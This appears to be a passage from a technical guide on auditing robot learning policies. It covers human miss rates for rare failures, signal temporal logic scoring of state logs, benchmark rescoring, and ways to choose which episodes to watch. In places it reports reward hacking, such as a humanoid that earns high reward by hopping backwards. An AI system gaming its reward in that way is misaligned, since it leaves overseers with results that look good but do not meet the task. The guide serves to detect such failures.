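Even experts seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. About 1% of the cases read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers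 that had been missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory cases were a test, so prevalence was not the only difference, but the researchers argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic.

The experiment closest to watching a policy used dashcam videos. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. The drivers missed hazards more than twice as often when 4% of clips contained one as when 50% did. Warning people about the effect beforehand did not remove it.

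Kosovicheva and Wolfe's team let one group correct each answer, to address an earlier objection that people in such studies press "no" out of habit and realise their mistake too late. The effect persisted. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, later sorted the same clips by how dangerous other drivers had rated them. Among the most dangerous quarter, people still missed at least twice as many hazards when hazards were rare. But in the group that could correct its answers, the effect for this quarter shrank to 6 percentage points and was no longer statistically clear. Mistaken presses may therefore account for a good part of the misses when the hazard is obvious.

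In most of these studies, the viewer's willingness to report a target changes. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell targets from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence they want before saying yes). In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, since the smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

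Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they put more weight on attention in explaining why people miss rare targets. If they are right, shorter viewing sessions might help an auditor more than an instruction to flag anything doubtful.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to robot videos, because none of these experiments used them. One reason to expect a smaller effect is that auditors normally don't get feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a considerably larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Song and Wolfe measured how dangerous a clip had to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, before half of viewers called it a hazard. Rarity raised that threshold by 0.30 with feedback and by 0.13 without it. Another reason is that the drivers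 saw each clip once, for a third of a second, while an auditor can replay a video. A robot that falls over also usually stays on the floor, and few viewers will miss that even if it happens once in a thousand episodes.

Brief or ambiguous failures are more worrying, such as a toothbrush that lifts off the teeth for a second or a foot that drags for two steps. After 200 good episodes, a viewer might notice the dragging foot but let it pass, even though the same viewer would have flagged it in a batch full of failures.

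Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes fail, and the viewer misses 30% of the failures and wrongly flags 10 good episodes. The viewer then flags 17 clips, and a second look at those is enough to clear the good ones. But the three missed failures are among the other 983 clips, which nobody plans to watch again.

Viewers may also miss a failure because they rarely see that kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, someone checking videos of a robot arm may become very good at noticing a common failure, such as a dropped cup, and still overlook the one episode in which the arm brushes a person's face.

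### Checking the viewer

The method Evans and Birdwell's team used can also test the viewer, and the team suggests it as a routine check for radiologists. An audit team could take episodes known from the state log to be failures, perhaps from an earlier version of the policy, and slip them into the videos under review. The share the viewer catches estimates the share of real failures the viewer would catch, provided the planted ones are about as hard to see. Only a few should be planted, because the test becomes too easy if failures are no longer rare.

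Planting known failures among the clips is more useful for measuring how often viewers miss rare failures than for reducing those misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding known cases to a screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen every image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to make people miss fewer rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was to interrupt the session with bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether they had found them. This also produced more false alarms, which is a poor trade for a radiologist who has to call a patient back, but may be a good one for an auditor, who can clear a false alarm by rewatching one clip.

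The experiments in *Errors in visual search* suggest that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second person watching separately has a good chance of catching one that the first person missed. People tend to miss hard-to-see targets every time. If the robot's own arm hides the contact point, a second viewer will probably miss the contact too, and the money is better spent on another camera angle or a force signal.

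### Motives the robot does not have

Viewers also infer things from a video that aren't true of the program. In the first of two studies in *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed nine people a reinforcement learning program learning to move a small character across a frozen lake without falling into holes, and asked what they thought was happening. The participants talked about what the character wanted, remembered and had realised. One inferred that it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward had no term for safety.

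The set-up invited such answers, because the character looked like an elf and one question was what was going on in its brain. So for the second study the team used robots and dropped the mention of brains. Thirty-four people watched clips from early, middle and late in training of a cleaning robot crossing a room full of vases and a robot arm pushing a box of medication towards a patient. Before each task, they read an explanation of its reward.

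Their 816 answers still often attributed human thinking to the robots. Some people thought the arm meant to place the box safely for the patient, but its reward depended only on the box's distance from the target and on delivery. One person wrote that the cleaning robot divided the room into four quadrants and worked through them from right to left to learn where the obstacles were. Its program stores a table of numbers, one for each action in each position, and does not represent quadrants. A few people, though, wrote that the robot had no goal or was not making decisions at all.

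The questions were still somewhat leading, because asking what goals a robot has suggests that it has some. The participants also had to imagine themselves as the robot's teachers, which differs from inspecting a finished policy. Their estimates of how much of the task each robot had learned followed its real progress, and they noticed that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm faster later. So the study gives no reason to think that people who talk about a robot's wishes are worse at judging whether it finished the job.

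Inferring a motive from the video becomes risky when a viewer uses it to predict what the robot will do elsewhere. A viewer who thinks an arm moves slowly near a patient because it is being careful will expect it to be careful near a child too. But the arm may move slowly only because its reward penalizes large motor commands, in which case a child's presence would not affect its speed. As with the networks that Gross and colleagues compared, a viewer can't tell which explanation is right from footage of one environment.

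Viewers filling in a rating form should describe what the robot did before they interpret it. A colleague can use the log to check a report that the gripper stopped 5 centimetres above the cup for two seconds, but not a report that the gripper was being careful.

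## Reading the state time series beside the video

To check a report that a gripper stopped 5 centimetres above a cup, someone has to find the right number in the log and know what it should have been. The simulated humanoid in the walk task has 151 numbers in its state alone, so plotting everything doesn't help much. It works better to find a signal (one logged quantity followed over time) for each part of the task's written criteria.

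### From a task description to a few plots

For walking and for placing an object, the result might look like this:

| Task | Part of the description | Signal to plot | What a good episode looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Moves forward at 1 m/s | Forward speed | Rises from zero, then stays near 1 m/s |
| Walking | Stays up | Torso height | Roughly level, with a small bob at each step |
| Walking | Walks instead of hopping or sliding | Contact of each foot with the ground | The feet take turns, and at least one is always down |
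| Walking | Doesn't strain the motors | Torque (turning force) at each joint | No long stretches at the motor's limit |
| Placing | Takes hold of the object | Gripper opening and contact force | The opening stops at the object's width as the force rises |
| Placing | Handles it gently | Contact force | Stays below a limit fixed beforehand |
| Placing | Puts it in the right place | Object pose (position and orientation) | Ends within an agreed distance and angle of the goal |
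| Placing | Lets go and leaves it there | Gripper opening and object pose | The gripper opens after the object arrives, and the pose then stays constant |

For placing, the order of events matters as much as the values. If the plots share a time axis, an early release is easy to spot because the gripper opening increases before the object reaches the goal.

*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari et al., 2026) automates much of this translation in order to train robots. A vision-language model receives a fixed list of statements that can be true or false at any moment. For handling objects, the list includes "grasped", "released", "at goal" and "static". For four-legged walking, it includes whether each leg is in contact and whether the trunk's height and pitch are steady. The model takes a video of the task and identifies which statements matter and in what order. If the list lacks something important,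 the model must report the gap rather than invent a new statement.

Atasever and colleagues don't let the model choose any numbers, such as how near counts as "at goal". They fit those to 70% of a set of successful robot episodes, then use the other 30% to discard requirements that successful behaviour doesn't meet. An auditor could divide the work the same way, taking the events from the task description and the numbers from episodes that people have already judged good. But any fault those episodes share could affect the numbers. If the robot squeezes the cup too hard in every "good" episode, the fitted force limit will be too high.

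It also helps to know which signals exist. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, present a tool that connects to a simulator, lists its objects and their signals, and checks written requirements while a policy runs. Their example is a LIBERO task in which a robot arm puts a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and closes it. They write four requirements:

- The cabinet's bottom drawer ends up shut.
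- No contact force on the robot reaches 140 newtons.
- Neither wrist torque command has gone beyond 12 newton-metres in the past second.
- No torque command anywhere in the arm has gone beyond 80 newton-metres in the past second.

None of these four requirements mentions the bowl, so an arm that gently closed an empty drawer would satisfy them all. The list is only meant to illustrate the tool, and the benchmark's own success test covers the bowl, but an auditor could easily make the same omission. Comparing the requirements with the task description, one clause at a time, should catch it.

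### When the plot and the video disagree

In another LIBERO task, the arm has to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. Mensah and Kress-Gazit describe an episode that the benchmark counted as a success. A viewer would see a finger press the stove's button and the pot end up on the stove. But the plot shows contact force above 140 newtons for more than half a second while the finger is on the button. Only the log could have revealed that the episode fails on force, because a hard press looks much like a light one.

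The backward-hopping humanoid from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is the opposite case, with a fault that is obvious within seconds on video. The hop earned a high reward, so plots of the four quantities in that reward must have shown them close to their targets for much of the run.

The hop could also have been found in the log if someone had plotted the right signals. Foot contact would show moments with neither foot on the ground, which never happen in a walk, and the torso's heading would differ from the direction of travel. Video helps viewers notice faults that nobody wrote a requirement for. The auditor can then often write a requirement that rules out the fault and check every other episode automatically.

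Jerky motion can likewise be plotted, but somebody has to decide to compute a measure of it. Bhattarai, Selder and colleagues (2026) include videos in *MyoInteract*, a system for training simulated people to point at targets and press buttons, partly because jitter and unnatural postures are hard to see in numbers. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measure smoothness with a score computed from the speed of the robot's hand, where more negative values mean rougher motion. For one bowl-pushing policy, the score ranged from −2.72 to −11.13, and the episodes at both extremes were successes.

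### Scoring a requirement

An auditor with a few episodes can draw the limit on each plot and look for crossings, but with hundreds it is easier to have a program check them. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing requirements about signals over time. It gives each episode a yes or no and a robustness score, which is positive when the episode meets the requirement and negative when it violates it. The size of the score is the margin by which the episode meets or violates the requirement.

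Write x(t) for the logged state at step t, and ρ for the score. The basic unit is a predicate, a condition of the form f(x(t)) ≥ 0. For a minimum height of 0.10 metres, f is the height minus 0.10. For a force limit of 140 newtons, f is 140 minus the force. The main rules are:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Predicate: f(x(t)) ≥ 0 | ρ(t) = f(x(t)) |
| A and B | ρ(t) = min(ρ_A(t), ρ_B(t)) |
| Always A, during a time window | ρ(t) = the minimum of ρ_A(t′) over all steps t′ in the window |
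| At some time A, during a time window | ρ(t) = the maximum of ρ_A(t′) over all steps t′ in the window |

"And" takes the smaller score because both parts have to hold, and "always" takes the minimum because one bad step breaks the requirement. "At some time" needs only one good step, so it takes the maximum. "Not A" reverses the sign of A's score. Atasever and colleagues use windows that run forward from step t, while SPECOLA uses windows that run backward so that it can compute the scores during the episode.

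Suppose a robot carries a cup for four steps. It must keep the cup at least 0.10 metres above the table and its grip force at or below 140 newtons.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score for "always" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (m) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | |
| Height − 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | +0.01 m |
| Force (N) | 60 | 90 | 150 | 80 | |
| 140 − force | 80 | 50 | −10 | 60 | −10 N |

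The cup always cleared the minimum height, by 1 centimetre at worst, but the grip exceeded its limit by 10 newtons at step 3. The score for both requirements together is the smaller of the two margins, −10, so the episode fails.

That verdict is right, but the size of the combined score is unreliable because it comes from comparing metres with newtons. If the force had peaked at 130 newtons, its score would have been +10 and the combined score +0.01. The height requirement would then look a thousand times tighter than the force requirement, but only because height is measured in metres. In millimetres, the height margin would also be 10, and the two requirements would tie.

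The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a scale before taking the minimum. Dividing by the limits gives 0.01/0.10 = 0.10 for height and 10/140 = 0.07 for force, so force is slightly tighter. Another option is to divide by how much each signal normally varies. If height varies by 5 centimetres between good episodes and force by 20 newtons, the scaled margins are 0.2 and 0.5, and height is tighter again. A positive scale never turns a pass into a fail, but it can change which requirement looks closest to failing. The auditor should report the scales or, better, keep a separate score for each requirement.

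The problem also comes up with real robots. Kress-Gazit and colleagues preferred that an arm pushing a bowl not touch the table. They wrote that whenever a contact sensor reads above 100, the end of the arm must be higher than 0.25. The sensor reads about 20 without contact and over 500 with it. The score for "if A, then B" is the larger of B's score and the negative of A's score. An arm that never makes contact therefore scores about 100 − 20 = 80, while an arm that does make contact scores its height minus 0.25, which is close to zero. As a result, the team's plot of six policies shows one group of episodes near 80 and another near 0.

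In the episodes near 80, the robot never touched the bowl it was supposed to push, and it met the requirement only because it failed the task. Those episodes were no safer or better than the others. A requirement that begins with "whenever" needs a second requirement that checks whether the event happened.

### What the success counts left out

Mensah and Kress-Gazit used SPECOLA to rescore episodes from LIBERO and from RoboDojo, another set of robot tasks. They ran each policy 50 times on a LIBERO task and 25 times on a RoboDojo task. They rewrote each benchmark's success test as a formula, so a positive score means the episode passed, and the size of the score shows how narrowly it passed or failed. On 36 LIBERO tasks, monitoring left the actions and simulator states byte-for-byte identical, although the control loop took about 18% longer.

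Some failures looked like successes. One task is to put two mugs on two plates, and the benchmark requires each mug's centre to be less than 30 millimetres from its plate's centre. The policy VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 episodes and π0.5 in 45. All five of π0.5's failures were within 4 millimetres of the threshold, with both mugs resting on their plates. Judged by the written instruction, these episodes would pass, and both policies would score 50 out of 50. The original gap was also weak evidence of a difference between the policies, because if five failures fall at random among 100 episodes, all five belong to the same policy about 6% of the time.

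A second example is less convincing as a case of false failures. The robot had to put a box of chocolate pudding in a basket. VLA-Adapter succeeded 46 times and OpenVLA 26 times. VLA-Adapter's narrowest success cleared the threshold by 0.056 millimetres and OpenVLA's nearest miss fell short by 14.9 millimetres, but in the pictures both boxes are just inside the basket. The benchmark's line between those two is certainly arbitrary, but loosening the threshold by 14 millimetres would not turn any of OpenVLA's 24 failures into a success. In the worst of them, at −448.5 millimetres, the robot had put a juice carton in the basket instead. The policies really do differ here, and the scores show that the threshold does not explain the difference.

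Separate scores for the parts of a goal can show why an episode failed. RoboDojo's task is to stack three bowls and return both arms to where they started. π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 25 episodes, and the benchmark gave each of the six failures a partial mark of 15 out of 100. In one failure, the bowls were stacked but the arms had not returned. In another, the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over. The other four failed in both ways. Whether an arm out of place matters once the bowls are stacked depends on the job, but the identical marks don't show that any episode failed that way. Showing each part separately also avoids the scaling problem, since this goal mixes degrees with centimetres.

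Other successes did not last. LIBERO ends an episode, and its video, as soon as the goal is met. Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran 47 successful two-mug episodes of a policy called OpenVLA-OFT and let it act for one more second. The reruns matched the originals exactly up to the moment of success, but the goal then held for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one episode, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted the mug another 26.5 millimetres.

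The other 31 episodes may not be failures, because a robot still holding the mug may put it down properly a moment later. But they show that the benchmark often stopped too early to tell. An auditor should record for a second or two past the first success, and require the object to be released and still.

The success test did not include force. On the stove task, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 trials and π0.5 in all 50. Of those 99 successes, 89 exceeded the 140-newton limit at some point, in every case while a finger was pressing the button. An "always" score depends only on the worst step, so it could not distinguish a brief knock from a long, hard press.

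Mensah and Kress-Gazit then wrote a more detailed rule. The force must never reach 280 newtons, and if it goes above 140, it must come back down within half a second. Under this rule 27 of the 99 successes fail, 23 of them because of sustained presses and 4 because of single-step spikes. (A spike in one row of a log might also be a contact artifact like the one that threw the can, so it deserves a second look.)

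The limit comes from the same safety standard that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* cites for the scratching robot. The standard covers contact with people, and nobody was touching the stove. The violations therefore show that the policies pressed harder than would be acceptable against a person's hand, not that they damaged anything.

### Linking plots to playback

Checking a video against plots in a separate window is slow because the viewer has to match times by hand. Several tools link the two. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) presents one for policies that play a simple version of the video game Doom. Moving a slider selects the same moment in the video and on several timelines, which show data such as the probability of each action and whether an item is in view. The tool also displays the contents of the network's memory.

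One of the three experts who tried the interface noticed on the action timeline that the policy had repeated one action for almost 15 steps. The expert replayed those steps and saw the character in a dead end, turning right until it faced the other way. The expert then found a similar stretch where the character had gone back into the same dead end. Both would have been easy to miss in a long video. Another expert felt "overwhelmed at first" by the interface but soon got used to it.

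Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020) took a similar approach in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* with a tool called Vizarel. Hovering over a point on a plot brings up the image for that step. Vizarel can also plot the parts of a reward separately, which Deshpande and colleagues suggest could help designers avoid reward hacking. In the boat race, for example, separate lines for points from targets and progress round the course would have moved apart early on.

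SPECOLA's viewer plays an episode's video in a web browser with a plot of the episode's robustness score over time, and does not need the simulator. This is probably the most useful of the three for an audit, because the score already takes the requirement into account. An auditor can go straight to the moment the score drops below zero without having to remember what a normal wrist torque is.

### Do plots help people find failures?

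In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that people given a video and plots did no better than people given only the video. The comparison was part of a study mainly about a system that uses a language model to narrate what a robot is doing.

Wang and colleagues filmed a one-armed, wheeled home robot trying to put a cup in a sink, and chose four episodes with one failure each. Twenty-four people watched all four episodes, using a different interface for each. The first interface showed only the video from the robot's camera. The second added line plots of every joint and base reading, synchronised with the video. The third showed the video with selected frames and the robot's current stage in the task, and the fourth added written narration to these. The pairings were rotated so that no interface was always used with the easy episode. Participants were asked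 when each failure happened, then told the correct time and asked to explain the failure. Three robotics experts marked the explanations.

People with the raw plots, a screen full of unlabelled curves, were no more accurate than people with video alone, either at finding the moment of failure or at explaining it. The interface with narration did best on accuracy and speed. The readings did help the narration system. In a separate test without people, it located failures 50% better and explained them 19% better when it had the robot's internal readings and task plan as well as images.

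The experiment differed considerably from an audit. The robot followed a script instead of a learned policy. Participants all knew that each episode contained a failure, so the experiment could not test whether plots help people notice one. Most had little experience with that robot and could not have known what its joint readings should look like. Each interface also got only 24 answers per question, so a difference of 10 or even 20 percentage points could go undetected. The plots had no thresholds marked on them. A few well-chosen signals with marked thresholds seem much more likely to help, but this is still untested.

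Comments from users of MyoInteract support this. Bhattarai and colleagues ran a workshop in which 12 people, most of them new to reinforcement learning, trained a simulated arm and then spent about five minutes judging the result from plots and videos. Several found the videos an intuitive way to understand what the policy did. One participant wanted "way less metrics and a focus on the most important ones", with a better description of what each meant. Another wanted the metrics linked directly to the behaviour in the video, much as DRLViz and Vizarel had done years earlier. But someone else asked for an additional metric, the arm's movement speed. These comments show what participants preferred, but the workshop did not check whether their judgements of the policy were correct.

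Some of the plots were clearly useful. The system's developers found that recording success separately for each target in a sequence could reveal a target the arm could not reach, which an overall success rate had hidden. A reasonable starting point for an audit is to show one plot for each written criterion, with its limit drawn in, and let the reader click to see everything else.

### Where plots can mislead

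Many thresholds are arbitrary. Nothing about a mug on a plate changes at 30 millimetres, but moving that limit to 34 would have raised π0.5's success rate from 90% to 100%. With robustness scores, an auditor can easily count how many episodes would pass under a slightly looser or stricter limit. The exact threshold doesn't matter much if the count barely changes, but if it changes a lot, the auditor should watch the episodes near the threshold.

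Changing a rule after seeing the results is riskier. The revised force rule for the stove cut the number of failing episodes from 89 to 27, and Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote it after looking at those same episodes. This revision has a good independent reason, because the safety standard also treats sustained and momentary contact separately. But an auditor who keeps adjusting limits until the policy passes learns very little, so a revised rule needs to be tested on new episodes.

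A plot also can't show what happened between logged samples. SPECOLA takes only one observation per action, so the count of spikes above 280 newtons may be too low. Plotting software joins the samples into a continuous line, which hides the gaps between them. Plotting the samples as dots makes the gaps visible.

Many of these signals do not exist on a real robot. SPECOLA relies on privileged state, such as exact object positions, which a simulator has and a robot would have to estimate. Mensah and Kress-Gazit list further obstacles to using it on physical robots, including sensors that report at different times and with different delays. The bowl-pushing test did work on a real arm, because it needed only the arm's own position and one added contact sensor. To score the position of a mug, a team would need a camera and software to locate it, and the score could be no more accurate than that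 estimate. If the estimate can be off by 5 millimetres, the team cannot tell from a margin of 0.056 millimetres whether the robot passed.

The hardest mistake to guard against is choosing an explanation after seeing the plot. With dozens of signals, at least one will nearly always look unusual just before a fall, and an auditor can easily mistake it for the cause. A jump in knee torque, for example, may be the policy's response to a slip that had already begun.

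A better approach is to check an explanation against other episodes, as one expert did when trying DRLViz. A number in the network's memory changed when green armour came into view, and the expert took it to record that the policy had seen the armour. In another episode the number behaved differently, so the expert revised the explanation to cover armour of either colour. Jaunet and colleagues treat even the revised readings as hypotheses to test outside the tool. An auditor can test an explanation by writing down what it predicts for other episodes before opening their plots. If the simulator allows exact replay, a stronger test is to change only the suspected cause and see whether the robot still falls.

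## Choosing which episodes to watch

A program can check every logged episode against a written requirement, but a person has to watch the videos, and a simulator can produce far more video than anyone has time for. A thousand full episodes of the walk task last more than five hours. An auditor therefore has to choose which episodes to watch, and the right choice depends on the question. Random sampling is suited to estimating how often the policy fails, while deliberate selection is usually a faster way to find out what its failures look like.

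### What a clean random sample rules out

If a policy fails in a fraction p of its episodes, the probability that m independently drawn random episodes all succeed is (1 − p)^m. For example, if a robot falls in 1% of its episodes, the chance of seeing no fall in 20 random clips is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean sample. The auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

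(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of that size would be below 5%.

| Random episodes, all clean | Failure rate still possible (95% bound) | Chance of missing a 1% failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Below 0.01% |

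Beyond about 50 episodes, the bound is close to 3/m. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 3,000 therefore takes about 9,000 episodes without a failure, or 50 hours of walking videos. A single failure raises the bound substantially, so with one failure in 20 episodes, failure rates up to 21.6% remain possible.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, which is easy to violate without noticing. A deterministic policy that starts from the same saved state in a repeatable simulator will produce the same episode every time, so 20 runs count as one draw. Similarly, 20 runs of either shirt-folding policy from its three easy starting conditions would have looked perfect. The auditor should draw starting conditions at random from the range the robot will face in use.

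The bound also holds only if test conditions don't change. It doesn't apply to the next checkpoint, or to the same robot in a rearranged laboratory. The auditor has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because a team that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 20 clean clips in a row.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the viewer catches every failure. If the viewer catches only 70% of them, the bound after 20 clips with no observed failures rises from 13.9% to 13.9/0.7, or about 20%. One way to estimate that percentage is to plant known failures among the clips, as radiology researchers have done.

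### Watching the lowest scores

The easiest way to select episodes deliberately is to use the state log. A program computes each episode's robustness score (the margin by which it meets or violates a written requirement), and the auditor watches the episodes with the lowest scores. If ten episodes in a thousand break a force limit, this method finds all ten at once.

However, this ranking finds only violations of requirements that somebody thought to write down. A humanoid hopping backwards could score well on speed, height and posture, so its episode would be among the last to be watched. The order also depends on how the auditor scales requirements measured in different units, such as newtons and metres, so it is safer to take the few lowest-scoring episodes on each requirement separately.

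A few of the highest-scoring episodes are also worth watching. In the bowl-pushing test, an auditor who watched only the lowest-scoring episodes would have missed those in which the arm never touched the bowl.

### Moments when the choice of action matters

Other methods pick short moments instead of whole episodes, and they use numbers that the policy's training has already produced. Many reinforcement learning methods learn an action value, written Q(s, a). It estimates the future reward if the policy takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

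I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In an empty Pac-Man corridor, going left or right leads to much the same score, so the state has low importance. If a ghost is just to the left, the two moves have very different values, so the state has high importance.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the policy for 50 games and keeps the five most important states. Each becomes a clip of 40 steps, including ten after the important state, so that a viewer can see how the situation arose and what followed. After picking a state, the program ignores the next 50 steps so that clips don't overlap.

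Five clips chosen this way may show five nearly identical escapes from a ghost. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar clip already in the summary and replaces that clip if the new moment is more important. A less important moment of a different kind can then stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested both versions on people recruited online. They trained three Pac-Man policies, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and these policies scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched summaries of two policies at a time, with the score hidden, and chose the policy they would like to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice.

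In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and the first clips from the policy's play. The odds of a correct choice (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically clear only for the medium-difficulty pair, the policies trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

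The first clips gave the worst results on the pair of policies that should have been easiest to compare. Several participants described the best policy as reckless, so Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game. Someone who watches a video from the beginning until they run out of time could misjudge a policy in the same way.

In the second experiment, with 48 people, the basic and diverse versions both beat random clips, with odds ratios of 3.1 and 5.2 respectively. The diverse version did significantly better than the basic one only on the hardest pair of policies, where its summary of the weakest policy happened to include a clip of Pac-Man getting eaten.

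These experiments measured whether people could pick the better of two policies. In a separate task, participants said which kind of summary they found more helpful. They tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS, but the preference was statistically clear only for the best policy. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it left out.

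### What the importance formula distorts

The action values come from the policy under inspection, which is a problem if the policy is bad. A policy that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous may give similar values to fleeing and staying put. The formula will then rate the most dangerous moments as unimportant. Amir and Amir acknowledge this and propose combining importance ratings from several policies.

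The formula also works less well when a policy has many possible actions. The simulated humanoid's policy outputs 61 numbers at every step, and in almost any state some combination of them would make the humanoid fall. So the gap between the best and worst actions would be large nearly everywhere, and would do little to identify the moments worth watching.

Later researchers changed the formula. Some replace the worst action with the average of all actions, and others with the second best. The choice can reverse the order of two moments, as in this invented example with four actions:

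| | Action values | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment A | 400, 390, 380, 50 | 350 | 95 | 10 |
| Moment B | 400, 300, 300, 300 | 100 | 75 | 100 |

Moment A has one disastrous action and three good ones, so almost any policy would choose well there. Moment B has only one right action, so it is probably the better clip for an auditor who wants to see whether the policy has learned something difficult, but the original formula ranks A first.

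All three versions also favour unusual moments over typical ones. A viewer who sees five narrow escapes could conclude that the policy is often in danger, when it may spend most of its time in empty corridors. Amir and Amir noticed that participants often justified a choice by pointing to one event, and they recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions there. They identify these states in two ways. The first is to check whether the entropy of the policy's action probabilities is below a threshold, as happens when one action gets nearly all the probability. The second is to check whether the best action value exceeds the average action value by more than a threshold. They found the second more reliable.

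The entropy rule makes sense only for policies that act randomly where the choice of action makes little difference. Huang and colleagues used a training method that rewards this randomness. Ordinary training can produce a policy that is almost deterministic everywhere, in which case every state looks critical.

To make a summary, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of driving, kept the 10% with the highest criticality, sorted those into ten groups of similar states, and showed the most critical state from each group.

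This kind of summary can also reveal a fault through what it leaves out. If a car's critical states include pedestrians on crossings but never pedestrians elsewhere in the road, the policy may not have learned to stop for pedestrians outside crossings. But the viewer has to notice the omission, and the first of two studies suggests that people find this hard.

In that study, 72 people learned about a policy for the table-tennis game Pong. The researchers showed five groups sets of critical states that they had put together by hand, with at most one error in each set, and told the sixth group only that the policy won 95% of the time. People who saw the paddle make a wrong move trusted the policy much less. Leaving out a critical state, or adding one that wasn't critical, did not significantly change their ratings.

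The second study used two trained driving policies with similar crash rates. One crashed every 700 steps on average and the other every 640, but the one that crashed more often also failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. Sixty people saw either critical states, randomly chosen states or one minute of continuous driving. They then rated their trust in each policy and said how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations.

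People who had seen critical states tended to give the better policy higher trust ratings, but the difference wasn't significant. However, they were the only group significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one.

The same group was also less inclined than the others to take control from either policy in critical situations. This is an improvement for a passenger in the better car, but an auditor should be wary of a format that also makes people more comfortable with the worse one. The study measured trust and willingness to intervene, not how well people could predict what the car would do.

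### Common, rare, good and bad moments

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select clips by several criteria at once:

- Frequency: the states the policy visits most or least often.
- Certainty: the states in which its actions vary least or most. The measure is −Σ p ln p / ln N, where p is the share of visits on which the policy took each of N actions. It is 0 if the policy always does the same thing and 1 if it takes every action equally often.
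- Value: states that the policy rates at least as high as every state that can follow (maxima), or at least as low (minima).
- Sequences: the likeliest route from a minimum to a maximum, which shows the policy getting out of trouble.

They tested these on the game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then jump across a river on floating logs. One of their three policies played well. The second could detect cars from too far away, which made it overcautious. During training, the third had received such a large penalty for drowning that it never crossed the river.

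The analysis included 77 of the 82 participants. Each participant saw six of the 11 types of summary, with the three policies side by side. They believed they were watching human players, and judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels, and whether it needed help.

Sequeira and Gervasio then compared the pattern of ratings across the three policies with the pattern of the policies' real performance. In this table, 0 means the two patterns matched and 1 means they differed as much as possible.

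| Clips shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half maxima, half minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain states | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain states | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Half certain, half uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each of the six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
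| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

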